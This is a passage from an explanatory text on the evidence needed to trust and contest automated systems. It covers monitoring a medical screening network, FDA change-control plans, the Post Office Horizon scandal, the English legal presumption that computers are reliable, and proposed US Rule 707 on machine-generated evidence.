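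Even this assumes that every miss is discovered. A flagged patient sees a specialist within days, but one whom the network wrongly cleared may not be diagnosed until next year's screening, or until her sight fails. Recent months therefore look better than they were, so the hospital should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up. It can also send a sample of cleared patients to a specialist. At the tested rates, the network clears about 8,760 patients a year, of whom 18 are urgent, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about one urgent case. Sampling more heavily from patients who scored just below the threshold should find more, but the hospital would then need to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the rate of misses.

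Overrides arrive sooner but are ambiguous. If specialists overrule the network less often, it may have improved, or they may have stopped checking. Complaints also arrive early and can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. They are useful only if the people investigating them are willing to conclude that the system was at fault.

### When a change voids earlier evidence

Retraining weakens old test results, but evidence can also become invalid when the network stays the same. For each change, the team needs to ask which assumptions in the assurance case are no longer true.

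| Change | Evidence the team needs again |
|---|---|
| The hospital buys a new camera | Test results on photographs from that camera |
| The hospital lowers the threshold for flagging a patient | Both error rates, which it can recalculate from stored scores |
| The clinic begins to screen children | Safety requirements, data and test results for children |
| Specialists stop reviewing patients whom the network cleared | The argument that the whole clinic is safe |
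| The supplier retrains the network | Test results for the new version |

When a product is built on another company's language model, the supplier may change the model without the product's developer doing anything. The contract should therefore fix the version or require notice of changes. Developers can also run a set of test questions every day to catch unannounced changes.

### Approving updates in advance

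If every retraining needed a new regulatory review, a manufacturer might leave a known fault in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024.

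A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the eye-screening network, the plan might allow retraining on photographs from new cameras. It would specify where the photographs come from, who labels them, how well a new version must perform for each camera, and how the hospital can return to the old version. The plan could not cover adding a different disease, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

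The approach works well for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test, but repeated attempts make it less reliable. Suppose the plan accepts any version that misses no more than 38 of 1,000 urgent patients. A version with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 4% of the time. If a manufacturer tried ten such versions, each on a fresh set of patients, the chance that at least one would pass is about one in three. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger results after each failure, and the manufacturer should record the versions that failed.

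### The Post Office Horizon case

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, used it to record sales, cash and stock. If Horizon showed more cash than the branch held, the Post Office usually told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. Many used their savings or borrowed from relatives. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

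Some of the shortfalls did not exist. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a sub-postmaster moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 incidents of the same kind at 88 branches over about five years. Other faults produced "phantom transactions", which nobody at the branch had entered.

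Fujitsu's staff could also access branch accounts remotely and insert transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, some of these transactions looked as if the sub-postmaster had made them. For years the Post Office denied that such remote access was possible. The denial mattered in court because, if nobody else could alter the accounts, the sub-postmaster was the obvious suspect.

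Fujitsu kept a known error log, which described faults and how to deal with them, and separate records of each investigation. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else was having trouble. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a fault that had affected about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told the lawyers for Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, about the fault before a jury convicted her later that year of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

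Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, lost a civil case in 2007 over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of more than £300,000, which bankrupted him.

A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, sued the Post Office, which at first resisted disclosing the error log. The claimants' expert later obtained it, along with many of the investigation records. On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that its 2010 replacement was better but had a significant number of faults. He listed 29 bugs and found that faults in both versions had caused false shortfalls. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, point out that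 Fujitsu's own records made this ruling possible. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

Horizon had no learned component, and its faults were ordinary. Monitoring failed because the Post Office treated disputed shortfalls as debts or crimes instead of possible signs of a fault, so complaints from hundreds of branches did little to change its view of the system.

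### How the computer came to be right by default

Until 2000, the law in England and Wales required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of the facts it stated only if there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been operating properly, unless the malfunction did not affect the document.

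According to *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020), lawyers increasingly found these formalities cumbersome. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Courts would then fall back on an old presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Judges had applied it to speedometers and traffic lights. If the defence produced evidence that a computer might have been faulty, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had worked. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, effective in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

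The Law Commission foresaw the danger and expected courts to apply the presumption so that nobody was convicted merely for failing to produce evidence of a malfunction when they had no way to obtain it. This safeguard failed the sub-postmasters. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that they could not get the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption because the Post Office and Fujitsu held it.

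Section 69 might not have protected them either, because a prosecutor could satisfy it with a written certificate, and a Fujitsu employee might well have signed one. Ladkin and colleagues, who are computer scientists, criticise both the old rule and the new one. Taken literally, section 69 required proof that a system worked correctly, which almost nobody can give for a large accounting system.

### Testing the presumption

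The Law Commission relied on a remark by the legal scholar Colin Tapper that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data. Ladkin and colleagues respond with examples of errors that were neither. Intel's Pentium chip gave wrong results for certain divisions, but apparently no user noticed until a mathematician compared its results with those of older machines. In a Welsh case, prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records because their entries did not match those on a hospital computer. The trial collapsed when a technician from the supplier admitted what had caused the discrepancies.

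They also cite a 1984 study in which Edward Adams of IBM examined faults in software running on thousands of computers. About a third of the faults in nine products were so rare that each would cause a failure at most once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would probably never appear on a single machine. But if 10,000 branches each ran the software, a fault that appeared once in 5,000 years would appear about twice a year somewhere in the network, and a large program may contain many such faults.

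Ladkin and colleagues therefore reject the presumption even for software with an excellent record, and want courts to start by assuming that any software is fallible. They accept that this does not settle a case, because fallible software still gets most things right, so they say the court should ask how likely it is that an error affected the evidence in dispute. It should first look at the system's history of reported errors, and then at the kind of evidence. A software error could easily produce one wrong total, but is unlikely to produce a long and coherent exchange of emails. Finally, the court should ask whether the system meets the basic standards for its job, such as, for a bookkeeping system, not recording transactions nobody made.

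### A reliable system and a disputed shortfall

The most important of their arguments concerns an event that either a person or a computer could have caused. If both kinds of failure occur at random and independently of each other, the probability that the computer caused a particular one is its share of the total:

P(computer) = computer failures ÷ (computer failures + human failures)

A system's overall reliability can be misleading, as this invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 branches each process 50,000 transactions a year, or 500 million in total. The software creates a false shortfall once in 5 million transactions, so it handles 99.99998% of them correctly. The table shows all the shortfalls that remain unexplained after a routine check.

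| Cause | Frequency | Shortfalls per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 1 in 5 million transactions | 100 | 62.5% |
| Theft by the branch manager | 1 in 250 branches | 40 | 25% |
| Honest mistake that nobody traced | 1 in 500 branches | 20 | 12.5% |

The software is the most likely cause of an unexplained shortfall, and three in four managers who have one are innocent of theft. The software's accuracy across all transactions is almost irrelevant, because people are prosecuted only over transactions that don't balance. Other managers' experience is also a poor guide, because a false shortfall affects an average branch only once in 100 years. Nine in ten managers could work for a decade without seeing one, and might sincerely testify that the system had never given them trouble.

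The manager's behaviour can change these odds. If 90% of innocent managers report the problem to a helpline, but only 30% of thieves do, the reported cases include 90 software faults, 18 honest mistakes and 12 thefts. The chance that a manager who reported the problem is a thief then falls to 10%.

If the software had a tenth as many faults, it would cause 10 of the 70 unexplained shortfalls, or about 14%. Theft would then be the most likely cause, at 57%, but this is still far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the better software might not change the verdict. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as money in the manager's bank account.

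The calculation depends on knowing what caused past shortfalls, and Ladkin and colleagues would use only cases in which the cause is agreed. If an organisation blames the manager every time, it will record 160 thefts and no software faults, and each wrongful conviction will look like more evidence that the software works.

### The case for keeping routine evidence simple

The main argument for the presumption is that most computer evidence is correct and undisputed. In its 2025 call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the Ministry of Justice warned that computer evidence features in many fraud and sexual offence cases and in very large numbers of driving cases. If section 69 were restored unchanged, it could now cover text messages and social media posts. Even one extra hour of work in each of 100,000 routine cases would occupy about 60 full-time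 staff for a year, and defendants and victims would wait longer for trials.

This objection is strong against demanding fresh proof in every case, but much weaker against requiring organisations to disclose their error records, because a supplier can prepare these once and update them for every later case. Courts can also limit the detailed inquiry to disputes in which the computer's output is central to the charge.

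The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out evidence that a device "merely" captures or records, such as photographs, emails and breathalyser readings. But a breathalyser also calculates its result. A better reason to treat it differently is that a blood test can check the reading independently, as Ladkin and colleagues note. The sub-postmasters had no equivalent check on Horizon.

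### Slow reform in Britain

*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, announced proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested. The government did not call for evidence until January 2025, and the call closed that April.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). Under the amendment, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

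The amendment would have left most routine cases unaffected, which answers much of the concern about delay. But its protection would have depended on those court rules. Without the error log, a sub-postmaster in 2010 might have struggled to persuade a judge that there was anything to challenge.

Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem not by legislation but through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He also described a letter from the minister comparing other countries. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. That makes the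 worst fears about delay less plausible, although it does not show how much of a burden the stricter rules impose.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to continue the work. Procedural rules could help a great deal if they required early disclosure of error records, and officials can revise them faster than Parliament can amend an Act. But the rules made in June 2026 did not add this requirement.

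### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts have a different gap. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any AI tools, and to apply them reliably, but it does not clearly apply when someone presents an AI's conclusion without an expert. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. His abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, says that no rule squarely prevents this.

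Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The evidence rules committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to use AI without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

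After receiving more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft for further study. The draft would cover artificial intelligence instead of all machine-generated evidence, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

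The draft note to judges sensibly advises that if nobody can explain how a system with learned components reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. The party relying on the system could still establish its reliability by having an expert describe the training and by presenting studies that show a low error rate. The quality of those studies is therefore crucial, because one that tested different people or an earlier version of the system would do little to support the disputed output.

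The revised rule probably wouldn't have helped the sub-postmasters, because it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon mostly added up transactions. The British amendment would have covered any computerised system. That scope seems better, since a court can convict someone on a false total as easily as on a false prediction.

Rule 707 may never take effect. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario is moving ahead with its own civil rules and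 expected to have a text in November.

### What a person contesting an output needs to see

Anyone can find out that a chatbot has invented a court decision by looking it up, but most people cannot check a score that a model has given them. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example stops a woman's payments because its model, which is 97% accurate, flagged her claim as fraudulent. To challenge the decision, she would need more than the accuracy figure. If 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model is right 97% of the time on both honest and fraudulent claims, it flags 97 fraudulent claims and 297 honest ones, so about three in four flagged claimants have done nothing wrong.

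| What the office should show her | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| The information the model used about her, and where it came from | The office counted one month's wages twice |
| The model's version, her score and the threshold | The office tested a different version |
| The share of flagged people in similar circumstances who proved innocent | The model often flags people with irregular hours |
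| Known errors, complaints, overrides and later fixes | Other people reported the same problem |
| A record of everyone who changed her data | Somebody altered her file after she applied |
| The result of running the model again with the disputed information corrected | The mistake caused the flag |

Several of these match what judges should consider under the draft note to Rule 707: whether the training data represents the people in the case, what records the system keeps, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system. The error history comes from Ladkin and colleagues' first test. For a learned component, it should include the groups and conditions for which the model performs badly.

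The office can provide the last item only if it has kept the exact version and inputs. For a language model, the office must also have kept the full instructions, any documents the model retrieved and the settings that control randomness. Even then, the same question may produce a different answer, in which case the office should run it many times and report how often the answer changes. A written explanation from the model is a poor substitute for these records and repeated runs, because it may be false even if it reads well.

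Companies may object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. A court can allow only an independent expert to examine the model, or let the woman's lawyers submit test cases without seeing it. Neither concern justifies withholding her own data or the error rate for people like her. Most people in her position cannot afford an expert, so the office should have someone compare the flag with payslips and other records that did not pass through the model.

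If the office has not kept these records, a court should give the model's output little weight. Ladkin and colleagues note that a badly engineered system is more likely to have faults and less likely to keep reliable evidence of them. Presuming that the output is reliable would therefore reward the office for not looking for faults.
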